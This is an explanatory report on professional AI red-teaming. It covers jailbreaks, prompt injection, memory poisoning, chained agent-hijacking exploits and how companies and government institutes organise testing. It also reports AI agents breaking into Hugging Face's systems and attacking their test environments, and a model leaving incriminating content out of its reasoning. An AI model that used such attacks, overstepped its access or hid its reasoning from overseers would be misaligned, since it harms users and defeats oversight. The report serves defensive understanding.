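# Professional AI red-teaming: who does it, how companies organise it, and whether it keeps pace with public attackers

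## What red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose, with permission, to find failures so that its developers can fix them. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers usually type requests in ordinary language and look for answers that the model should have refused to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Companies red-team their models before release and often afterwards. Many summarise the results in a system card, which they publish with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

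Once a model is public, anyone with an account can attack it too. Most disputes about professional red-teaming arise because unpaid members of the public now do work similar to what companies pay experts to do.

### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the colour a later origin. In its account, the US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, which during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. The phrase itself seems to be American, since *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates its formal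 use by the US military to the 1960s.

Computer security adopted the method. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, with forming red teams in the 1980s to probe classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. The job stayed much the same, with someone on the defender's side playing the attacker within agreed limits and reporting back.

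*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to extend red-teaming to AI, and it listed the skills required as an open question. Microsoft started a dedicated team a year later. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nine months later, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

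Axios, in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), reported that "red-teaming" in AI had come to cover any programme that lets users see which prompts produce bad outputs. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, defined it as "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and alongside the model's developers. Under this definition, dedicated red teams most often do the work, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

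The definition remained a reference point after the order ended, but it is loose. Because it uses "most often" rather than "always", testing could satisfy the wording without any adversarial attack, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition left open which risks to test for, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have and how they should report their findings. Their comparison of six exercises supports the objection. Some organisations ran one round of testing and others ran several, and the public could see specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only three cases. A company can therefore call a model "red-teamed" after months of expert attack or after much less effort.

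### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Companies train models to refuse certain requests, ban abusive accounts, and add classifiers, which are separate models that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. For example, a museum might run a chatbot for children and set a riddle every week. It could train the chatbot to refuse when a child asks for the answer, then add a classifier that checks every reply and blocks any that contains the answer.

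A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Suppose a museum's chatbot is meant to keep the answer to a riddle secret. A child who gets the answer by asking for a bedtime story about an owl solving the riddle has jailbroken the chatbot. If the owl story also extracts next month's riddles, the staff discount code and the plot of an unannounced exhibition, it is a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works across many kinds of blocked request. Universal jailbreaks worry companies most because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new technique for each question.

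Researchers have to decide how much forbidden help a model must give before an attack counts as successful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of classifiers as a defence, testers received eight harmful queries and had to find a strategy that drew detailed answers to all of them. An AI grader scored each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of one from a model with no safeguards. Under a rule like this, a vague and useless answer is not a successful attack. A looser rule would count many more jailbreaks in the same conversations, so a jailbreak count is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

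Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that act for a user by browsing websites, reading email or running programs. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a restaurant might add invisible text to its web page instructing any AI reader to rank it first. If a user asks an agent to pick a good vegetarian restaurant and the agent follows those instructions, it will recommend that one. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, and may never find out about it.

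Every safeguard fails sometimes, so companies layer several, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitoring. The usual measure of these defences' effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. An earlier update in the series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time. The 2026 edition also reports that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, but describes the rate as still relatively high.

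### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring. Every model gets the same tasks, which makes scores comparable but also makes the test predictable. A red-teamer instead chooses each question based on the model's last answer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes human testers as most valuable where no reliable benchmark exists yet, for instance when a model gains a new ability such as speech. The testers' findings can then become a benchmark. If they discover a type of request that the model should refuse, the company can turn it into an automatic check and run it on every later version.

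Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether novices complete a task better with its help than with an internet connection alone. A model can have a dangerous ability but reliably refuse to use it for strangers, or it can lack the ability and refuse nothing. Under the safety frameworks that large developers have published, a company commonly evaluates capabilities first, then adds safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk, often with the help of red-teaming. In practice, capability evaluation and red-teaming can overlap. OpenAI sometimes gives its outside testers an early model without safeguards, and at that stage they are partly measuring capability.

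AI red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a computer system, network or application to find weaknesses before real attackers do. CSET observes that a person red-teaming a chatbot may never hack anything in that sense; the attack can be a paragraph of plain English. Software companies can often patch a vulnerability, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues that the two professions should merge, points out that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. Agents are already bringing the professions closer because they connect a persuadable model to databases, payment systems and other conventional software.

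NIST, the US standards agency, ran model testing, red-teaming and field testing side by side in a pilot programme (NIST, 2025). According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming looks at adversarial or malicious use, and field testing observes human users in realistic scenarios.

### Why one clean test proves little

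Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told CSO Online that an attack might work one, ten or 90 times in 100 (*AI red teaming comes of age*, 2026). Testers therefore have to ask how often an attack works as well as whether it works.

The arithmetic is simple and rather discouraging. Suppose an attack succeeds, on average, once in 100 tries. One try misses with probability 0.99. If the tries are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of seeing at least one success is

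1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If an attack works on average once in 100 tries, the chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ. A tester needs about 69 tries (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99) for an even chance of seeing it work, and 299 for a 95% chance. A tester who stops after ten tries has less than a 10% chance. If the attack works once in 1,000 tries, an even chance takes 693 tries and a 95% chance takes 2,995.

Public attackers face the same odds on each attempt but make far more attempts. If 100,000 people each try the one-in-100 attack once, about 1,000 will succeed. Real attackers also do better than the formula suggests, because they adjust after each failure. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about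 7%, so a test that allowed a single attempt would have made the same system look several times safer.

If an attack fails three hundred times, that is decent evidence that its wording rarely or never works against that version of the model, but it is no evidence about wordings nobody has thought of. Red-teamers need imagination to find those.

### Who attacks AI models

Several groups attack a company's AI models with its permission. Internal red teams are employees whose job is to attack their own company's models or products. Outside contractors and domain experts supply knowledge that the staff may lack, such as medicine, law or the politics of a particular region. Government institutes also test models, often by agreement with the developers, and sometimes help to run public contests, such as the one CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.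 Bounty hunters look for flaws and are paid for those they report through bug bounty programmes, while contest entrants compete to break models under set rules.

Others have no such arrangement. Independent jailbreakers attack released models out of curiosity or for reputation, and many post the results. Criminals want help that models are meant to refuse, or control of someone else's agent, and have good reason to keep working methods secret. The public record of jailbreaks therefore probably overrepresents people who want attention for their work.

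Permission, much more than skill, distinguishes red-teamers from public attackers. An external red-teamer is any outside person or organisation that tests with the company's consent, whether under contract, by agreement or for a reward. Professional testers are people inside or outside the company who do this as paid or institutional work. A public attacker is anyone who attacks a released model without being engaged by the company. The same person can be a bounty hunter at one time and a public attacker at another. All of these groups can use automated red-teaming, in which an AI model or program writes, tries and improves the attacks.

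### Continuing, keeping pace and being enough

People who ask whether professional red-teaming "works" may be asking whether expert testing continues, whether it keeps pace with public attackers, or whether it is enough, and each question needs its own evidence.

Whether a company continues testing depends on staff, contracts and time. System cards, job advertisements and published agreements provide some evidence of this. A company can count as continuing to test even if it only gives two testers a long weekend before launch.

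Whether professionals keep pace with public attackers on a given model depends on whether they found failures before outsiders did, and on how many of the outsiders' discoveries they had missed. The public evidence is lopsided because professionals' misses make news, while most of their successes are known only inside the company. A flaw that testers find and engineers fix before release never becomes a public jailbreak.

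Whether testing is enough depends on how much damage a failure could do and on the other defences around the model. An attack that works one time in 100 is tolerable if it reveals the answer to a museum riddle, but alarming if it produces instructions for building a weapon. Testers could find as many attacks as the public does and still leave a model unsafe, if both groups keep finding new attacks faster than the company can block them. Testers could also be some weeks behind the public without much harm, if monitoring catches the attackers and the model cannot do much damage in the meantime.

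## How red teams work inside AI companies

Large AI developers organise their internal red teams in different ways. Microsoft has published an unusually full account of its own.

### Microsoft's AI red team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar launched Microsoft's AI red team in 2019, according to CSO Online, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft staff, dates its official start to 2018, as do the company's other documents. The field was then so small that its members joked they could all fit in a 14-foot catamaran. At first the team attacked machine-learning systems much as security teams attack any other software. When GPT-4 arrived, the team's existing attacks stopped working, and it had to rebuild its tools and methods.

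The team also needed people with different skills, because a security engineer can tell whether a program has leaked a password but may be a poor judge of a chatbot's reply to a grieving user. Microsoft says its separate groups testing for security flaws and for harm to society began working together. Siva Kumar's team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. By 2025 its members were fluent in 17 languages between them, including Flemish and Telugu, according to SC Media. Microsoft hopes to fill the remaining gaps partly through the External Red Team Alliance, a network of outside experts that it announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

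The AI red team remains separate from Microsoft's cybersecurity red team, although the two work together more and more closely.

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's red team tests the models and products that Microsoft designates as high-risk, and it works independently of the teams that build them. Developers generally manually red-team everything else themselves, with tools and guidance from the red team, and the results then go to a launch review.

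A lot therefore depends on which products Microsoft classes as high-risk. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). But in the twelve months to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but most products and features almost certainly launch without an attack by the central team. Developers know their own products well, but they may share the assumptions that produced a flaw.

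Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a council that meets quarterly to oversee the company's responsible AI programme, and a board committee also follows the work. In its account of this structure, Microsoft doesn't name the executive to whom the red team reports. Outsiders can't easily judge how independent the team is without knowing who sets its budget and priorities.

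### Lessons from 100 products

By October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them. One was to start with the possible damage and work backwards. The same model might help one customer write short stories and another summarise patient records, where a mistake could be far more serious.

A model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. Testers would waste their time encoding instructions for a small model that can't decode them, but a larger model may understand them. The larger model may also be easier to jailbreak because it is better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

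The red team found that simple attacks often worked as well as more complex ones, and sometimes better. Academic researchers often calculate attacks from a model's inner workings, which takes a lot of computing power and usually requires access that commercial systems don't give. In one operation, the red team tested a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but was much easier to exploit through images.

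Some failures don't require an attacker. The team tested how chatbots responded to people in distress, including a user who had lost a loved one. It also checked an image generator for gender bias by asking for scenes with people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without specifying their genders. Testers ran each prompt 50 times, because one image would have shown very little, and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, but most safety research assumes an attacker.

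As the number of products grew, Microsoft's red team could no longer test everything by hand. It built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates variations of an attack, sends them to a model and scores the replies. An AI grader can handle simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team asks specialists to judge those answers. Testers may also have to read a lot of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams support their mental health and let them step away from the work.

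The last lesson is that the work never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find, but it can't guarantee that nobody will find it. They therefore borrow a more modest goal from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. In early 2025 they judged that most models still took little effort to jailbreak.

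### An engagement from start to finish

Microsoft's cases and policies, with a few details from OpenAI, give a fairly complete picture of how a product is red-teamed. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email.

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause a failure, how they could do it and what damage would follow. Microsoft's version identifies the system, the person testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. For an assistant that summarises emails, testers might imitate a scammer who sends a message containing hidden instructions. The weakness is that language models often struggle to distinguish instructions from the material they read. If the attack works, the summary contains a malicious link, and a user who clicks it could lose data or install malware.

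The testers then need access to the product. With an ordinary account, they can find out what an outsider could do. Testing the model without its filters as well shows them how much the product depends on those filters. Microsoft tested its image generator, MAI-Image-1, without filters first and then repeated the tests with them on. Without filters, the model produced some harmful images when testers prompted it adversarially, so a filter failure could have let such images through.

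Testers often begin by hand, then use automated tools to try variations of anything promising. They may also combine several weaknesses. In one operation, Microsoft's red team got a product to reveal internal functions, then to write a program that used them. Running the program gave the team private user data. Testing only for offensive answers would have missed this.

For each successful attack, testers record the steps to reproduce it, the weakness it exploits and its impact. They should also record how often it works, because an engineer who tries it once and sees it fail may conclude there is nothing to fix.

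Each finding then gets a severity rating. Microsoft's "bug bar" sets out categories and severity levels for common AI vulnerabilities and harmful content. Ratings help engineers decide what to fix first, but they are hard to compare between companies. One company could call a jailbreak severe that another calls moderate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes work with industry partners to define a common rating system for jailbreaks.

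Microsoft's red team then hands its findings to the product team, because its job is only to identify risks. Some fixes are routine. When testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated component that could let attackers reach internal systems, its engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Changing a model's behaviour can involve harder choices. The developers of MAI-Image-1 made a filter more sensitive to reduce the risk of worrying images of children, and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

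After developers fix a weakness, testers attack the model again. Microsoft ran several rounds of attacks and fixes on its Phi-3 language models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These regression tests can't reveal new weaknesses, so OpenAI also ran fresh rounds of automated red-teaming.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can limit the harm from a bad decision by releasing the product in stages. For example, Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork, an AI agent for office work, through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

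### Agents and whole products

Copilot Cowork can send emails and manage calendars, so testers can't judge whether it is safe from its replies alone. An agent might refuse to reveal the payroll after it has already emailed it to a stranger. Testers also have to check which files the agent opened, which messages it sent and whether the user had allowed these actions.

Some agents also remember information between conversations, so an attacker may be able to plant a false memory that affects a later task. Microsoft's red team has developed expertise in this kind of attack, known as memory poisoning. Testers who clear the agent's memory before each conversation would miss it.

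Before Cowork's release, the red team helped Microsoft's reviewers identify the main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Cowork's own developers then ran the evaluations. In its account of the case, Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no attack success rates.

Some of Cowork's protections would help even if an attack fooled the model. The agent needs the user's approval to send or change anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also can't access anything the user can't. These limits fit the advice of Bullwinkel and colleagues that developers should assume a model exposed to untrusted material could produce any output. Testers therefore need to find out how much damage a misled agent could do, as well as how easily they can mislead it.

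The model is only one part of the product. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne compares it to a car's engine and tells companies to "red team the entire car". Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a flaw in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces they arrived in. The models were working normally, so prompting them would not have exposed the problem. Engineers had to change how the products transmitted data.

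Agents can also cause harm without a malicious user. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

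That is a large improvement under test conditions, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Testers who rely on that reasoning could therefore miss more misbehaviour.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Despite its name, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mostly evaluates what AI models can do. Anthropic describes the team's job as testing the full extent of AI systems' capabilities and anticipating what comes next, with a focus on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. In 2025 the team's blog covered Claude's performance in hacking competitions, the month it spent running a small office shop, and an experiment on how much it helped staff operate a robot dog.

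A separate Safeguards team works on the models' defences. The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits for software flaws. To limit misuse, Anthropic routed risky requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in the system card that this made Fable 5 perform much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Safeguard testers then had to check whether someone could still get the stronger model to answer. The card includes results from internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research, also described internal and external attacks on the model in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

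The definition of a failure can change between versions of a model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model will help users find some software vulnerabilities, though its safeguards still cover the same kinds of risky exchanges as Fable 5's. A tester who gets the newer model to find a vulnerability may only have used a permitted feature, so testers need to know the current rules before they report a failure.

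Anthropic doesn't say on its Frontier Red Team page who the team reports to. In its account of the Astra launch, OpenAI describes the tests in much more detail than it describes the people who ran them. It mentions both internal and external jailbreak testing in the system card. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring provide further protection, so these figures don't show how often an attacker would get past all of OpenAI's defences.

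Google also has a dedicated AI red team, according to CSO Online. That alone doesn't show how the team shares the work with Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, or whether it can delay a Gemini release.

### Who can delay a release

Microsoft's and OpenAI's published rules leave the final decision on releasing a model to executives. For the company's most advanced models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires a written case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates then approve or reject the release. Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. The red team's findings may persuade executives to pause, but the framework gives the team no veto.

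The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* places a group of senior staff, called the Safety Advisory Group, between the company's testers and its executives. The group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The stated mission of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is to produce evidence of risks and develop early versions of defences, and it does not mention approving releases.

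Executives do delay models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a large training run until 28 August 2026. It also spent several weeks strengthening and testing Astra's safeguards before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that these measures increased computing overhead during development by 20%. But OpenAI was responding to a real break-in and to Astra's hacking abilities, so the episode is little evidence of whether a red team's findings alone would have stopped the launch.

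A company can also make a test result binding in advance. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation, which can block access, before its own staff can use Astra or similar models. Testers then don't have to persuade an executive each time a model fails, although someone still has to choose the pass mark.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the final release decision to executives, because red-teamers look for failures, and their findings alone can't show whether a model's benefits justify its remaining risks. But executives also have deadlines and sales targets, so they may be too willing to accept a risk that testers consider serious. Companies could make these decisions easier to judge by publishing how many severe findings remained unresolved at each launch and who approved the release.

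## How companies use outside testers

A company with its own red team still has reasons to bring in outsiders. Its employees can't cover every language, profession and kind of attack, and they are judging their own employer's product. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues explained in a November 2024 white paper how OpenAI designed this work at the time and gave four purposes for it: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding expertise and getting an independent assessment.

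### What outsiders add

Outsiders may notice a risk that nobody at the company was looking for. People testing GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into what looks like random characters. OpenAI then tested how well the model could disguise a text and whether another model could recover it.

Outside testers also check whether a company's existing safeguards work. OpenAI had built defences against sexually explicit images into DALL-E, but testers got around them with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

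Only a specialist can judge some answers. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop procedures for biology experiments. A tester without their training could not have told whether a procedure would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because testers will need to know more as models become more capable.

Independent assessment is the hardest of the four to deliver. A company has an interest in a good result, so a favourable verdict from outsiders is more convincing than one from its own staff. OpenAI also describes outside testing as protection against "self-confirmation", since a safeguard's designers may test only for the attacks they expected. But outsiders can solve this problem only if the company lets them investigate what they want.

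Outside testing has drawbacks too. It takes a lot of time and money, and legal limits or trade secrets sometimes rule it out. Each person who learns about an unpatched jailbreak could leak it. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that testers who see a model months early may get a head start over rivals in their own research or business.

### What each kind of access reveals

What testers can find depends on which version of the model they get. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access.

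Testers who get an unreleased model without safeguards can learn its capabilities early enough to influence its training. But such models are often awkward to use, so a poor result may only mean that the testers couldn't get the model to perform as well as it can. The company may also need engineers to set up a special version. Testers learn nothing about how well the finished product will resist misuse.

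If the unreleased model has some safeguards, such as trained refusals, testers can try to get past them. They can also examine abilities the model gained in later training. They still can't tell how the finished product will behave, because the company hasn't yet added the protections that surround the model.

A more complete version has safeguards in both the model and the system around it, such as classifiers. This is the closest testers can get to the product before release. But the company may not yet have connected the monitoring that detects suspicious users or the procedures for banning them.

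Only the released product has all the defences, including account bans. Testing after release can show how these defences work together, but the public can by then also exploit any flaw the testers find.

Deeper access makes failures easier for outside testers to find but harder to interpret. Suppose a company normally bans an account after five flagged messages but turns bans off for a tester. The tester then sends 200 flagged messages while developing a jailbreak. The jailbreak exposes a real weakness that the company should fix, but a criminal doing the same work would have gone through 40 accounts. A finding is therefore hard to judge unless the tester reports which protections were on.

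### The GPT-4o campaign

In 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Before the launch, the company worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, according to its answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI's staff usually make the first decisions in a red-teaming campaign, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model is likely to do. They list open questions about the model, decide which threats matter most and choose testers to match. The company gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously for GPT-4, but focused more on misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. Outside experts can then add risks that the staff hadn't considered.

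Companies then decide which versions of the model to share. Over several months, GPT-4o's testers had access to snapshots from different stages of training, some with more safeguards than others. This let them examine the model's abilities as well as its defences.

OpenAI also has to choose how testers will access a model. A programming interface lets them run attacks with scripts, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. A specialised platform can display several answers side by side. Testers looking for unknown risks are often told to explore freely, but those checking a known danger may be told to follow a set threat model.

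Testers then write up their findings, and OpenAI's staff compare each one with the company's policies. If no policy covers the behaviour, the staff have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

GPT-4o's testers found that the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the voice of the person talking to it. This could be used for fraud or impersonation, and it would be unsettling even during an ordinary request. OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices. It used the testers' recordings to develop a safeguard and automatic tests that detect when the model's voice drifts from the approved one. Because the recordings covered many accents, OpenAI also used them to check whether the model performed and refused consistently for different speakers.

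Companies can turn a few examples from testers into a much larger test. During the DALL-E 3 campaign, testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like theirs. A second language model sat between the user and the image generator, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each bad request or rewritten it safely. OpenAI could then easily repeat the test on later versions.

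### Experts, firms, bounty hunters and universities

OpenAI recruits many individual experts through its Red Teaming Network, which it launched in 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI invited people from fields such as law, finance, child safety and linguistics, and didn't require experience with AI. The company pays members when they take part in a project. Members can still publish their own research. But they have to sign non-disclosure agreements, as The Decoder reported at the launch, so an expert may know about a serious flaw and be unable to discuss it.

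Specialist organisations bring their own teams and methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, which studies how well AI agents work on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and the security firm Pattern Labs. According to a summary of OpenAI's terms by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, assessors sometimes see model reasoning that ordinary users can't, and can publish their findings after a review. The review can keep dangerous details out of print, but it also lets the company object to findings it dislikes.

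A bug bounty pays only for valid findings, so a company can invite many people to attack a product without paying for all their time. The rules have to define what counts as valid. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Reports of some other harmful actions by agents must show plausible and material harm.

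The 50% rule keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If a prompt injection works only 10% of the time and a criminal plants it where 1,000 agents will read it, the criminal can expect to hijack about 100 of them. Companies need another way to learn about these less reliable attacks.

Some bounties are open to anyone, while others admit only people the company has vetted. Vetting lets a company share an unreleased safeguard or a set of dangerous test questions with less risk of a leak, but it also shrinks the pool of testers and may exclude people with good, unusual ideas who lack the expected credentials. A bounty that attracts few reports is hard to interpret, because the product may be hard to break or the reward may be too small to interest good testers.

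Universities are less directly involved in product testing. Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, and the alliance has given money to 18 university labs on six continents. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and Pistorius (2026) reported the same amount for Professor Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington. If every lab received that amount, the gifts would total $450,000.

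The gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft doesn't direct the research towards its products, so much of the labs' work may never involve attacking a Microsoft model. The alliance has a second part for attacking those models, in which specialists join Microsoft's red team on tests that require particular languages, regional knowledge or technical skills.

These arrangements differ most in what testers can see and what they can tell the public.

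| Outside tester | Access | Pay | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | Versions the company chooses, often before release | Payment for each project | Non-disclosure agreements cover project work; experts can publish other research |
| Specialist organisations | Early versions, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Depends on the contract | They can publish after a company review |
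| Bounty hunters | Usually the released product; vetted hunters may see more | Rewards for valid reports | Depends on the programme's rules |
| University partners | Depends on the project | Unrestricted gifts from Microsoft | Labs choose their own research |
| Government institutes | Often the deepest, including safeguard designs | Public money | Depends on the government and its agreement with the company |

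### What government institutes saw in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its US counterpart in 2025 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Companies work with both voluntarily. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Adam Beaumont (2025).

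OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI gave CAISI's experts early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

CAISI's experts found two new software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked their use. They then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A tester who knew only conventional security, or only language models, might well have given up before finding the combined attack.

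AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI's testers prototype safeguards, internal policies and versions of the models without some of their protections. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and turned off account bans and some other defences so that they could attack parts of the system separately.

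From May to August, the two teams met roughly once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without passing through moderation. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing them. With bans turned on, OpenAI would probably have caught an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready.

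Anthropic gave both institutes similar access, as it explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it used to defend models such as Claude Opus 4 against jailbreaks. Testers could start with an unprotected model and move to better-defended versions as their attacks improved. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so even when an attack failed, they could tell whether a change had brought it closer to working.

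The institutes found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just patching that attack. The testers also built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic concluded that bounties and expert teams complement each other, because bounties bring in many varied reports while experts are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

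Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which naturally emphasise the fixes. AISI did confirm, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The testing took place while some experts worried that governments were losing interest in safety. Both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier that year, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

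### Government testing since 2025

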